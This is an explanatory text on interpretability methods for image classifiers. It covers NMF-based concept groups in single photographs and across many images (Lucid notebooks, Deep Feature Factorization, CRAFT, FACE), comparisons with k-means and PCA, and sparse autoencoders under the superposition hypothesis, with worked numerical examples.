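The non-negativity constraint usually makes NMF lose more of the activations than PCA, which has the smallest possible squared error for a given number of components. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compared methods on the penultimate layers of three vision models and found that PCA reconstructed the activations best and NMF second best. However, PCA's components were highly unstable, while those of NMF and k-means were the most stable. The constraint also prevents NMF from being used on layers with negative activations, such as the output of a ConvNeXt block.

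### Six groups in a photograph of a dog and a cat

Along with *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Google released a software library called Lucid and notebooks that let anyone rerun the paper's visualisations in a browser. The notebook on neuron groups runs a photograph of a dog and a cat through InceptionV1 and records the activations of mixed4d, one of the network's later layers.

A helper called ChannelReducer then flattens the cube, passes it to the NMF routine in scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library, and reshapes the result. The notebook sets the number of groups to six, which produces six maps and six recipes. It orders the groups from left to right by where each map peaks.

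To show what each group responds to, the notebook uses feature visualisation to generate an icon for the direction given by the group's recipe. The user sees the photograph, the six maps in different colours and a row of six icons. Pointing at an icon shows where in the photograph its group is active.

Finally, the notebook estimates what each group contributed to the scores for "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". It multiplies the group's map by its recipe, which gives the group's share of the whole activation cube, and applies the simple activation-times-gradient attribution to that share. These are the values that the notebook prints, rounded, with the difference between them added:

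| Group, from left to right | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 | 4.07 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 | −1.71 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 | −2.89 |

The network's probabilities depend only on the differences between its scores. Groups 1 and 2 therefore did most to favour the Labrador over the cat, and groups 5 and 6 did most to favour the cat. Group 4 raised both scores by nearly the same amount, so it had almost no effect on the choice between the two animals. Group 3 lowered both scores, but it lowered the cat's by more. Six rows are much easier to read than the contributions of hundreds of channels, and the maps show which part of the photograph each row corresponds to.

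The table leaves out the contribution of any activations that the six groups don't reconstruct. This kind of attribution is additive, so the contributions of the groups and the leftover activations would sum to the layer's total, but the notebook doesn't compute the leftover contribution. A user would therefore not find out if a few neurons with small activations had a large effect on the score.

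Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*, applied the method to a small network that distinguishes two types of white blood cell. Many of the channels' visualisations looked alike, so they wanted a coarser view. They factorised the second convolutional layer's 32 channels of activations for one cell into six groups, and made a map and an optimised image for each group. They also tried several attribution methods, but had difficulty getting useful information from them and did not publish the attribution results. The groups therefore show what the layer detected in the cell, but not what determined the network's classification.

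### Factorising gradients or attributions instead

The notebook forms its groups from activations and only afterwards estimates what they contributed, so opposing effects within a group can cancel out. Suppose two channels are always active in the same places, and one raises the Labrador score by as much as the other lowers it. NMF puts them in the same group, and the group's contribution is zero, although both channels had a strong effect.

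*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* recommends factorising activations to learn what the network detected, gradients to learn what would change its behaviour, or attributions to learn what caused the present result. A user can also balance these aims.

Factorising the activations, the gradients or the attributions can give quite different groups. In the example with five positions, suppose the gradient of the Labrador score is 1 for floppy ears, 0 for fur and −0.5 for whiskers at every position. Factorising the activations gives the same dog and cat groups as before, both including fur, and they contribute 8 and −6 to the score. The gradient matrix has the same row, (1, 0, −0.5), at every position, so a single component describes it. That component covers the whole image, including positions without ears, because more ear activation would raise the score anywhere. The attributions at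 position 5 are (2, 0, −1.5). Factorising the attributions across all positions gives one group for ears and one for whiskers, and leaves out fur because it had no effect on the score.

Gradients and attributions can both be negative, which standard NMF doesn't allow. The article mentions that "clever manipulations" of the matrix can make standard libraries serve other objectives. A simple one could be to put the positive and negative parts in separate columns and drop the minus signs. Another option is to relax the constraint. *Visualizing Weights*, a later article on the connections between neurons, condenses a neuron's many input weights into three dimensions with "one-sided NMF", which, judging by its name, constrains only one of the two factors.

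The article's single-layer figure factorises only activations, so it doesn't compare the three choices on a real photograph. *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) later combined NMF with attribution for a network that plays a video game, and used colours to show which types of object raised or lowered the network's estimate of its chances of success. It computed its groups from thousands of frames instead of one.

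### Matching the groups of neighbouring layers

People who want to follow a computation need groups in several layers, but groups found by factorising each layer separately may not match up. In an earlier layer, NMF might return a single group for all the fur in the photograph, while in the next layer it returns one group for the dog's head and another for the cat's. The fur group would feed both, so a user couldn't tell which animal's fur contributed to which head group.

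*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* avoids this problem by changing the earlier layer's matrix before factorising it. The procedure first estimates how much each neuron in the earlier layer contributes to each group in the later layer. It then splits every activation in the earlier layer into parts, one for each later group, in proportion to the absolute size of these contributions.

Suppose the fur channel has an activation of 2 at both position 1 and position 4. At position 1, it contributes 3 to the dog-head group and 1 to the cat-head group, so the activation splits into 1.5 and 0.5. At position 4, the contributions are reversed, so the activation splits into 0.5 and 1.5. The fur column becomes two columns, one with the values 1.5 and 0.5 and the other with 0.5 and 1.5. NMF can now assign the dog's fur and the cat's fur to different groups, even if no other channel distinguishes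 them. Adding the two fur weights in each recipe then converts the result back into a factorisation of the original matrix, because the two parts of each activation add up to the original activation.

Because the split uses absolute values, a neuron that suppresses the dog-head group gets the same share as one that supports it equally strongly. The matrix also grows quickly, from 512 columns to 3,072 with six later groups. The researchers were not confident that this was the best way to define compatibility and thought later work might replace it.

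In *A Peek Into the Hidden Layers of a Convolutional Neural Network*, Saini and Papalexakis (2018) linked layers differently, by factorising the input pixels and the activations of every layer together, with a shared factor that has one row per image. Each component links a set of images to the pixels and the neurons in each layer that are active for them. The method requires many images, and it groups neurons that are active for the same images, whether or not those in earlier layers affect those in later ones. Saini and Papalexakis describe their results, mostly on handwritten digits, as very preliminary.

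For one class of images, *NeurFlow* (2025) identifies the neurons that matter most in each layer and how they relate to those in the next layer. It then clusters these neurons into groups and arranges the groups in a tree. This puts influence between layers ahead of joint activity, whereas the 2018 method uses influence to adjust groups that still have to reconstruct the activations.

### One photograph as evidence

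The 2018 researchers acknowledged that any grouping loses information. Asking for more groups reduces the loss but gives the user more to read, and with enough groups there is again too much to read.

They also warned that groups from one image would not work well on another, so each image needs its own factorisation. This is because NMF cannot separate things that always appear together in the photograph. If the five-position image had contained only overlapping animals, with activations such as (2, 2, 3) and (4, 4, 6), a single group with the recipe (2, 2, 3) would have reconstructed the activations perfectly, without distinguishing dog from cat. Similarly, a photograph of one dog wearing one collar may produce a neck-and-collar group, whether or not the network represents necks and collars as related.

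Because the groups are computed separately for each image, a group's label is harder to check than a channel's. A group's combination of channels is a direction in activation space, so anyone could measure it on other images. But factorising another image's activations will produce different combinations, and group 3 in one photograph has no particular counterpart in the next.

The evidence that people find the groups meaningful was informal. The researchers reported from experience, without a controlled test, that groups from NMF seemed more independent and more meaningful than those from factorisations without the constraint. They had also chosen GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, which may have made the groups easier to read than they would be in other networks. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang,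 Madumal and colleagues, 2020) later reported an experiment in which 157 participants recognised NMF's groups more reliably than PCA's components, though PCA preserved the networks' predictions better. This supports the researchers' judgement about the constraint, but the groups in the experiment came from many images of a class, so it did not test groups computed for one photograph.

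## Groups shared across many images

A label for a group is easier to check if the group exists in more than one photograph. If a floppy-ear group had the same combination of channels in every image, a researcher could name it once, predict where it should be active in new photographs, and check the prediction. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, argues that people who assess the safety of a network need such units. An explanation of one image covers only that image, and nobody can read enough such explanations to judge a whole network.

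Each shared recipe is a direction in activation space, so researchers can compare two recipes by computing their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This shows whether the network represents similar things in similar ways. Researchers often call a shared group a concept and its recipe a concept activation vector.

### Stacking the images

To find groups shared across many images, the researcher stacks the images' position rows into one tall matrix and factorises it in the same way as for a single photograph. For ten images passed through the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, the matrix of strengths, H, has 1,960 rows instead of 196. The matrix of recipes, W, stays the same size, with one row of 512 weights per group, so all ten images share the same recipes. Each column of H holds one group's strengths in all ten images. Cutting the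 column into ten blocks of 196 and reshaping each block gives one heat map per image.

Stacking activations from many images can separate things that always occur together in one photograph. If a dog and a cat overlap everywhere in an image, its activations for floppy ears, fur and whiskers might be (2, 2, 3) and (4, 4, 6), which a single group can reproduce. One group is no longer enough after adding a row from a photograph of a dog, (4, 2, 0), and one from a photograph of a cat, (0, 1, 3). Two groups with the recipes (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) reproduce all four rows, and no other pair does, apart from rescaled versions of these. But if every dog in the set wears a collar, NMF may still put dogs and collars in one group.

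### Splitting a gymnast into parts

Collins and colleagues published this method in 2018 as Deep Feature Factorization. They tested it on iCoseg, a collection of 38 sets of photographs in which each set shows the same objects on a single occasion. They outlined the parts of the objects in five sets by hand and factorised the activations of VGG-19's last convolutional layer into increasing numbers of groups.

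In one set of images, a single group covered most of a gymnast's body. With two groups, the factorisation separated her midsection from her limbs, and with three, it separated her arms from her legs. With four, a new group covered the beam. The leg group stayed on her legs even when her pose changed. Each number of groups needed a separate factorisation, and the method does not force three groups to subdivide the previous two, so Collins and colleagues take the nesting as evidence that the layer itself represents parts within wholes. But a factorisation with more groups has to divide something, so only the fact that the divisions followed the body counts as evidence.

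To score the maps, they kept roughly the strongest quarter of each group's values across the set as a mask and computed the mask's intersection over union (IoU) with the hand-drawn outlines. With three groups, the IoU was 38% for the gymnast's midsection, 33% for her legs, and 22% for her arms and head. Maps from such a deep layer are coarse, so they match the outlines only roughly.

With a single group, the method was competitive with earlier methods at outlining the object shared by a set of photographs. The refined scores come from a further step that sharpens the maps using the original image.

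| Image set | One group (IoU, %) | One group, refined | Best earlier method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elephants | 65 | 76 | 75 |
| Pyramids | 57 | 70 | 57 |
| Taj Mahal | 41 | 51 | 91 |
| Gymnast | 43 | 52 | 94 |
| Statue of Liberty | 49 | 62 | 94 |

Collins and colleagues' method scored far below the earlier methods on three of the five sets, although they call the results comparable. Some of the gap probably comes from the masks. If an object fills half of the pixels in a set, a mask that covers a quarter of them can't score above 50%. The earlier methods were also built for outlining objects, whereas the factorised network was trained only to classify photographs, and its classes included neither pyramids nor the Taj Mahal.

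Three to five groups gave the best average match with labelled parts, though that number depends on how finely people had labelled the images. On a dataset with labelled parts of motorbikes, two of three groups divided the wheels into top and bottom, which were not labelled separately. A fourth group covered the riders, who appeared in 60% of the motorbike photographs. The matches were similar across the VGG family but distinctly worse for a ResNet-101.

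### Clustering channels or positions

An older way to form shared groups is to cluster the channels. Le, Yu and colleagues (2017) took each channel's highest activation in each image and used k-means to put the highly active channels into one cluster. Their method produces one heat map per image, so it can locate a whole object but not its parts. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, boxes drawn from their maps located the common object 42.0% of the time, compared with 42.9% for Deep Feature Factorization.

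Clustering assigns each channel to a single group, which is a problem if a channel belongs in two. In the earlier example with a dog, a cat and five positions, the floppy-ear channel has activations 4, 2, 0, 0, 2; the fur channel has 2, 1, 1, 2, 2; and the whisker channel has 0, 0, 3, 6, 3. Fur has a correlation of 0.33 with each of the other two. Correlations therefore give no basis for grouping fur with one rather than the other, while NMF can include it in both groups.

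K-means can cluster positions instead. Zhang and colleagues point out that k-means also factorises the same matrix, but it requires each row of H to contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so every position belongs completely to one group. The rows of W are the cluster centres. With two clusters, k-means groups the first two positions of the example as the dog and the other three as the cat, including the position where the animals overlap. It reconstructs all three cat positions as their average, (0.67, 1.67, 4). The total squared error is 11.8, whereas NMF with two groups has no error.

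*Sparks of Explainability* treats concept extraction as dictionary learning. In that view, k-means, PCA and NMF all learn a set of directions and rebuild the activations from them, but under different constraints.

### Comparing k-means, PCA and NMF

Zhang and colleagues compared the three methods on ResNet50 and other networks, fitting separate groups to the images of each class. They chose the last convolutional layer because everything after it is simple. The network averages each channel over all positions, multiplies the averages by a set of weights for the class, and adds a constant. In the notation used above, the class score is

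score = h̄Wv + ūv + b,

where h̄ contains the average strength of each group in the image, v the class's weights for the channels, ū the average activations that the groups fail to reconstruct, and b the constant. A group's effect per unit of strength is its entry in Wv, which is the same for every image. The term ūv is the contribution of the leftover activations, so the formula shows exactly how much of the score the groups leave unexplained.

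One study measured how much the groups preserve by replacing the activations with a reconstruction from the groups and counting how often the network still predicted the same class. It covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes and 200 species of bird, with 5 to 50 groups per class. PCA did best, NMF came close but fell further behind as the number of groups grew, and k-means did worst.

Another experiment tested whether people could recognise the groups. Each participant saw a photograph with one group's region highlighted and chose which of five rows of example images showed the same group. All five rows came from the same class. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

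| Network and images | NMF | K-means | PCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA on all three. Its lead over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that NMF's groups are at least as interpretable as clusters. How well NMF preserves the predictions is therefore a stronger reason to choose it over k-means than how well people recognise its groups.

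The participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, those who saw PCA components and those who saw NMF groups both reported 78% confidence, but the PCA participants got 38% right and the NMF participants got 74% right. The test was also fairly easy for all three methods, because each photograph came from the 10% that activated the group most strongly. It doesn't show whether a group has the same meaning when it is only weakly active.

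### Factorising crops instead of positions

*CRAFT* (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization for Explainability), by Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), changed what a row of the matrix stands for. The method starts with all the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it misclassifies. It then cuts them into crops and enlarges each crop to the size of a full image.

An earlier method, Automated Concept-based Explanations (ACE), cut out irregular image segments, filled the space around them with a constant value, and clustered their activations. The filling can affect the activations. Crops avoid this problem because many image networks are trained on crops anyway.

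The network processes each crop separately, and CRAFT averages each channel over all positions, so each crop becomes a row with one number per channel. NMF factorises these rows as before, and the crops with the highest strength for a group serve as its examples. For the class "chain saw", two of the six groups seem to correspond to parts of the saw (the engine and the blade), and the other four to a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

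Zhang and colleagues factorise positions, using a flattened matrix that doesn't record location. Fel and colleagues object that this finds concepts tied to a location, so that grass at the top of an image counts as different from grass at the bottom. The objection holds only if the network's activations for grass differ between the two places. Crops have a clearer advantage in that each row summarises a whole patch, but averaging discards where in the crop the group was active.

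Some groups remain hard to interpret, perhaps because late layers merge different things that belong to the same class. When a user decides that a group needs splitting, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which the group is strongest, records their activations at an earlier layer, and factorises those activations to split the group into subgroups. The user can repeat this step.

### Measuring a group in a new image

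Once the recipes are fixed, a new image needs no new factorisation. CRAFT finds the strengths h that best reproduce the image's activations a, by minimising

‖a − hW‖², with h ≥ 0.

This is called non-negative least squares. Because W is fixed, the solver can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, as it can in the full factorisation. With the dog recipe (2, 1, 0) and the cat recipe (0, 1, 3), the activations (4, 1, 0) give strengths of 1.8 for the dog and 0 for the cat. Without the non-negativity constraint, the cat's strength would be −0.08.

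A quicker alternative is to multiply the activations by each recipe and add up the products. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to see where a group is active. For the same activations, it gives 9 for the dog and 1 for the cat. The cat's score isn't zero because both recipes contain fur. Overlapping recipes can make a group look active where the factorisation would leave it out.

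CRAFT finds where in an image a group is active by computing how the group's strength would change with each pixel. The strengths come from a minimisation, not an explicit formula, so Fel and colleagues use the implicit function theorem, which gives a solution's rate of change from the conditions it satisfies. Any gradient-based heat-map method can then be applied to a group as if it were an output of the network. In one example, a ResNet50 classified a picture of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. An ordinary heat map would have shown only which pixels mattered. CRAFT also showed that the two most influential groups were dirt and what looked like ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

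### How much a group matters

A group that people recognise may have no effect on the network's decision. CRAFT estimates importance by multiplying each group's strength by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilding the activations, and running the rest of the network many times. A group matters if the class score varies a lot as its multiplier varies. The measure is the total Sobol index,

S = E[Var(Y | the other multipliers)] / Var(Y),

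where Y is the class score. The numerator is the variance that one group causes while the other multipliers stay fixed, averaged over the values at which they could be fixed.

If two groups have the multipliers M₁ and M₂ and the score is 3M₁ + M₂, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If the score is M₁ × M₂, each index is 0.57, and they add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction between the groups. The activation-times-gradient attribution used for the one-image groups uses only the slope at the actual activations, so it can miss the effect of making a group much weaker.

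Fel and colleagues checked the ranking by removing groups in order of importance on more than 100,000 images. The class score fell faster with the ranking based on Sobol indices than with an earlier one based on gradients.

### CRAFT with human users

The main human test measured whether explanations help people predict a network's behaviour. Participants studied images with the network's predictions and an explanation for each, then guessed its predictions for new images. The score is their accuracy divided by that of people who saw no explanations, so a score of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

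| Task | CRAFT | ACE | Best heat-map method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huskies and wolves, finding a bias | 1.53 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Leaves, a task hard for non-experts | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Red foxes and kit foxes, understanding failures | 0.87 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

CRAFT helped people a great deal with the biased classifier, but was only slightly better than simple heat maps on leaves. On the foxes, people did no better with any method than with no explanation, and they did worse with CRAFT's groups. Groups that people can recognise are apparently not enough to explain mistakes between two similar classes.

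Two smaller experiments, with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people, tested the splitting step. Participants tried to pick out the one crop of five that came from a different group. Experts succeeded 70% of the time with the original groups and 75% with the subgroups, which was not a significant difference. The other participants improved significantly, from 61% to 67%. When asked whether a crop fitted better with a group or with its subgroup, both experts and non-experts chose the subgroup about three quarters of the time. A subgroup contains fewer and more similar crops, so any sensible subdivision would be expected to produce some of this preference.

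### Factorising whole images

In CRAFT, a row of the matrix stands for a crop, and in Deep Feature Factorization it stands for a position. Coupled factorisation, which factorises the pixels and the activations of several layers together, uses whole images. Saini and Papalexakis (2020), in *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied it to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The method minimises the sum of

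‖D − PF‖² + ‖A₁ − O₁F‖² + ‖A₂ − O₂F‖² + …

where D holds the pixels of every image and A₁, A₂ and so on hold the activations of several layers. The shared matrix F records how strongly each image belongs to each group, while P and the O matrices record the group's pixels and neurons.

Most of the 20 groups matched broad categories such as trees, flowers, insects or people, although the network was never given these labels. Others were harder to explain, such as one whose top classes were motorcycles, bicycles and tigers. The groups shared fewer neurons in deeper layers. The method treats the same detector at two positions as two unrelated neurons, so its groups depend on where things usually appear. The pixel pattern for mountains, bridges and castles, for example, was blue at the top and green in the middle. The method therefore suits small, centred photographs better than scenes where objects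 can be anywhere.

### Testing a group by removing it

*Understanding RL Vision* provides the strongest test of a shared group in this early work. It studied a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and buzzsaws. The researchers stacked the activations from a few thousand frames, factorised the 32 channels of one layer into 16 groups, and labelled the groups by hand. Some labels were clear, such as "coin", but others were ambiguous, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

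More relevant groups came from factorising attributions to the network's estimate of success, after moving the negative parts to separate rows and dropping their minus signs.

They then edited the network's weights so that the next layer could no longer receive anything along a chosen group's direction. If v is that direction, this means multiplying the activations by I − vvᵀ/‖v‖², where I is the identity matrix. After they removed the buzzsaw group, the share of levels that the character failed by hitting a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures caused by enemies hardly changed. After they removed the group for enemies moving left, failures caused by those enemies rose from 0.16% to 4.69%.

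So the network used these groups for what their labels described. However, buzzsaws caused failure in only 32% of levels when the researchers made them invisible, so the network must have had other ways to detect them. Each recipe was also close to a single channel, so the edit was nearly the same as deleting that channel. The experiment is therefore equally good evidence for channels as units, at least in this small network.

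### Reconstructing activations without preserving predictions

Researchers still use CRAFT's sequence of steps, both as a tool and as a baseline to improve on. *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (Roberts, 2025) applies NMF groups and Sobol indices to a network's uncertainty instead of its class scores. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) describes a classifier that takes the groups from CRAFT's NMF step, keeps their definitions fixed, and predicts the class from a graph whose nodes are those groups. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) uses such groups to compare what different networks have learned.

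The groups can lose information that the network needs for its predictions, although these uses assume that they retain it. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly and replaced the activations before its final classifier with a reconstruction from CRAFT's groups. The network then classified only 40% of the "train" images correctly. NMF mainly preserves whatever makes up most of the activations, so it may drop a small part that distinguishes a train from a bus.

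Their method, FACE, adds a penalty to the usual objective:

½‖A − HW‖² + λ KL(p ‖ q),

where p and q are the network's predicted probabilities with the original and the reconstructed activations. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, FACE reconstructed the activations slightly worse than CRAFT, with an error of 0.50 against 0.45, but its divergence was lower, at 0.22 against 0.24. On a smaller network, MobileNetV2, the divergence fell from 0.40 to 0.22.

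The choice of objective can change the explanation. For photographs of rabbits, CRAFT identified the head as the most important group, while FACE identified the fur of the body. Bhusal and colleagues argue that FACE's explanation is closer to what the network uses. However, their tests mostly measure agreement with the classifier, the same thing FACE optimises, and they did not test whether people understand the new groups better or worse.

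### Choosing the number of groups and the images

Researchers still have to choose the number of groups. Collins and colleagues got the best matches with three to five, Zhang and colleagues used ten in their human study, and Bhusal and colleagues used 25. They tried values from 5 to 50 and found that their measures of agreement with the classifier improved sharply up to about 25 and little after that. This supports stopping at 25, but it isn't evidence that a class has 25 concepts. The groups can also depend on NMF's starting values, though Fel and colleagues found little variation between runs.

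*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) notes that most methods restrict the factorisation to one class, to avoid mixing up the classes, so each group is shared only across images of that class. At 25 groups per class, a complete account of an ImageNet classifier would have 25,000 groups. A grass group fitted to cows and another fitted to golf balls would have different recipes, and a researcher would have to compare them to decide whether they were the same unit. Channels don't require this comparison, because each channel is the same detector in every class.

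### Layers with negative activations

NMF requires non-negative activations. This was a mild restriction for networks that apply a ReLU after every layer, but many transformer layers produce negative activations. Mikriukov and colleagues set negative values to zero before applying NMF. The activations (3, −1) and (3, −5) then both become (3, 0), even if the next layer responds to them differently.

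The more common response is semi-NMF, which requires only the strengths to be non-negative and allows negative numbers in the recipes. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* uses ordinary NMF for ResNets and semi-NMF for vision transformers. Negative numbers in the recipes allow one group to cancel another. For example, if two groups have the recipes (1, 1) and (1, −1) and equal strengths, the second channel's activation is zero. Under ordinary NMF, zero activation in a channel means that every group whose recipe includes that channel is absent, but this doesn't hold under semi-NMF.

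*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that in small tests, semi-NMF can find features competitive with those of sparse autoencoders. Systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited.

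## Sparse directions that outnumber the neurons

The factorisations described so far divide a layer, or one class's activations in it, into between 2 and 50 groups. Researchers who accept the superposition hypothesis think this is far too few. Elhage and colleagues argue that an enormous number of features could be useful to a network, and that most are rare. For example, most positions in photographs contain no horizontal edge, curve or dog's head. Because rare features seldom interfere with one another, a layer with 512 channels could approximate a much larger layer in which each feature has its own neuron.

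If the layer holds several thousand features, dividing it into ten groups, or even 512, must merge many of them. Giving each feature its own unit then requires a dictionary with more directions than the layer has channels. Only a few of these directions should be active at any one position.

### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest useful example has three features and two dimensions. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart:

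a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

Elhage and colleagues calculate how much of a dimension each feature gets. For directions of length 1, they square a feature's overlap with every feature, including itself, add the squares, and divide 1 by the sum. Feature a overlaps with itself by 1 and with each of the other two by −0.5, so it gets 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds of a dimension. Together, the three features use two dimensions.

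Two coordinates normally can't determine three unknown strengths. The three directions add up to zero, so raising all the strengths by the same amount doesn't move the point. For example, strengths of (1, 1, 0), (2, 2, 1) and (3, 3, 2) all produce the point (0.5, 0.87). But if no strength is negative and at least one feature is absent, the only possible answer is (1, 1, 0). Every point on the plane has exactly one such answer, so knowing that the features are sparse makes up for the missing coordinate. When all three features are present, the strengths can't be recovered.

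Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, extends this to larger spaces. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) applies one of its main results to neural networks. If at most K of N features are active at once, M channels are enough to recover them with high probability when M exceeds some constant times K log(N/K). For 10,000 features with 10 active, K log(N/K) is 69. With 100,000 features and 10 active it rises only to 92, but with 10,000 features and 100 active it is 461. The number of channels needed therefore depends much more on how many features are active at once than on the total number of features.

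The result assumes that the activations are a weighted sum of feature directions, and that the directions are known. Klindt and colleagues have some evidence for the first assumption. They gave a vision transformer a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The sum of the activations for the first two pictures resembled the activations for the third, and photographs of a dog and a cat gave a similar result. However, this would also happen if elephants and balls had separate channels, so it isn't evidence that features outnumber channels. The second assumption is false in practice, because researchers have to learn the directions from the activations.

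### The parts of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the directions and a way to compute their strengths at the same time. It is a small separate network, which researchers train on activations from the finished vision network. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, give its general form. With a for the activations at one position and h for the strengths, the basic version computes

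h = ReLU(aE + b)

â = hD + c

The first line is the encoder, which turns the activations into one strength for each dictionary entry. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of the directions in the rows of D, plus a constant c. For a layer with 512 channels and a dictionary eight times as large, E has 512 rows and 4,096 columns, and D has 4,096 rows and 512 columns.

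Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise the loss

‖a − â‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + …)

over many positions. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength, and λ sets its weight. The directions in D may be no longer than 1, because otherwise the SAE could escape the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths.

Without the penalty, a large dictionary would be pointless. Any ReLU layer with 512 channels can be reconstructed perfectly from 512 directions, the channels themselves, and NMF with 512 groups can also give a perfect reconstruction. The penalty makes some perfect reconstructions better than others. In the triangle example, the penalty is 2λ for the strengths (1, 1, 0) and 5λ for (2, 2, 1), so it favors the sparse reconstruction.

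The penalty also makes the strengths too small. If the activations consist of one direction at a strength of 3 and the SAE estimates that strength as h, the loss is (3 − h)² + λh, which is lowest at h = 3 − λ/2. Two common variants avoid this. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths at each position. A JumpReLU SAE sets strengths below a threshold to zero, leaves the others unchanged, and penalises the number of active directions instead of their total strength.

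### Comparison with NMF

NMF and SAEs both minimise the squared difference between the activations and a product of strengths and directions. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) write the two methods as a single problem with different constraints.

| | NMF | SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dictionary size | Usually far fewer groups than channels | Usually several times as many directions as channels |
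| Sign of the activations | Zero or positive | Any |
| Sign of the strengths | Zero or positive | Zero or positive |
| Sign of the weights in a direction | Zero or positive | Any |
| Sparsity | A side effect of allowing no negative numbers | Set by a penalty or a fixed limit |
| Strengths in a new image | A separate minimisation at each position | One pass through the encoder |
| Fitting | Alternating updates of two matrices | Gradient descent on batches of activations |

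Since SAE directions can contain negative weights, they can cancel one another, as the groups in semi-NMF can.

Training in batches lets SAEs learn from far more data. Fel and colleagues trained them on up to 250 million positions per pass through the data, in four vision models including the convolutional ConvNeXt. With the same number of active directions, the SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately than two variants of NMF that accept negative activations, but the SAEs' dictionaries varied more between training runs.

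The one-pass encoder is fast but inexact. Sparse coding, the older method, searches for the best strengths separately for each set of activations. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes an SAE as an "amortised" approximation to sparse coding, meaning that one learned function replaces all those searches. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder this simple can't always find the best strengths, even where sparse coding can.

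The triangle shows why. Feature a should have a strength of 1 when it is present alone, at (1, 0), when b is also present, at (0.5, 0.87), and when c is also present, at (0.5, −0.87). Before the ReLU, the encoder computes a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. If this result equals 1 at three points that are not on a line, it equals 1 everywhere. The encoder would therefore also assign feature a its full strength when only b is present. Klindt and colleagues note that encoders with more layers recover the features better.

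### The geometry each SAE assumes

The encoder also restricts which concepts an SAE can find. According to Hindupur and colleagues, each dictionary entry in an SAE with a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. The entry can therefore match a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others.

Suppose the activation along some direction is 0 for plain surfaces, 1 for faint stripes and 3 for bold stripes. An entry that is active above 0.5 responds to both kinds of stripe, and one that is active below 2 responds to faint stripes and plain surfaces, so neither isolates the faint stripes.

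In a TopK SAE, an entry is active only if its strength is among the K largest, so the shape of the region where it is active depends on the other entries. This lets the SAE isolate some concepts that a single flat boundary can't, if those concepts lie at different angles from the origin. But K is the same for every input, so a TopK SAE suits only concepts that need the same number of directions.

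Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data in which each concept was a cluster of points. They scored entries by F1, which reaches 1 when an entry is active for every example of a concept and for nothing else. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU entries scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest. They never scored above 0.5 on a cluster nearer the origin that no line could separate.

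A second test used a 128-dimensional space containing five clusters, which spread over 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs captured 80% of a cluster's variation only when K was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated more entries for clusters with more dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE for concepts with both properties. It computes strengths from the distances between the activations and a set of learned points, then scales the strengths to add up to 1. SpaDE scored 1 on both two-dimensional clusters. In a test on DINOv2, a vision transformer, its entries also best matched the ten image classes.

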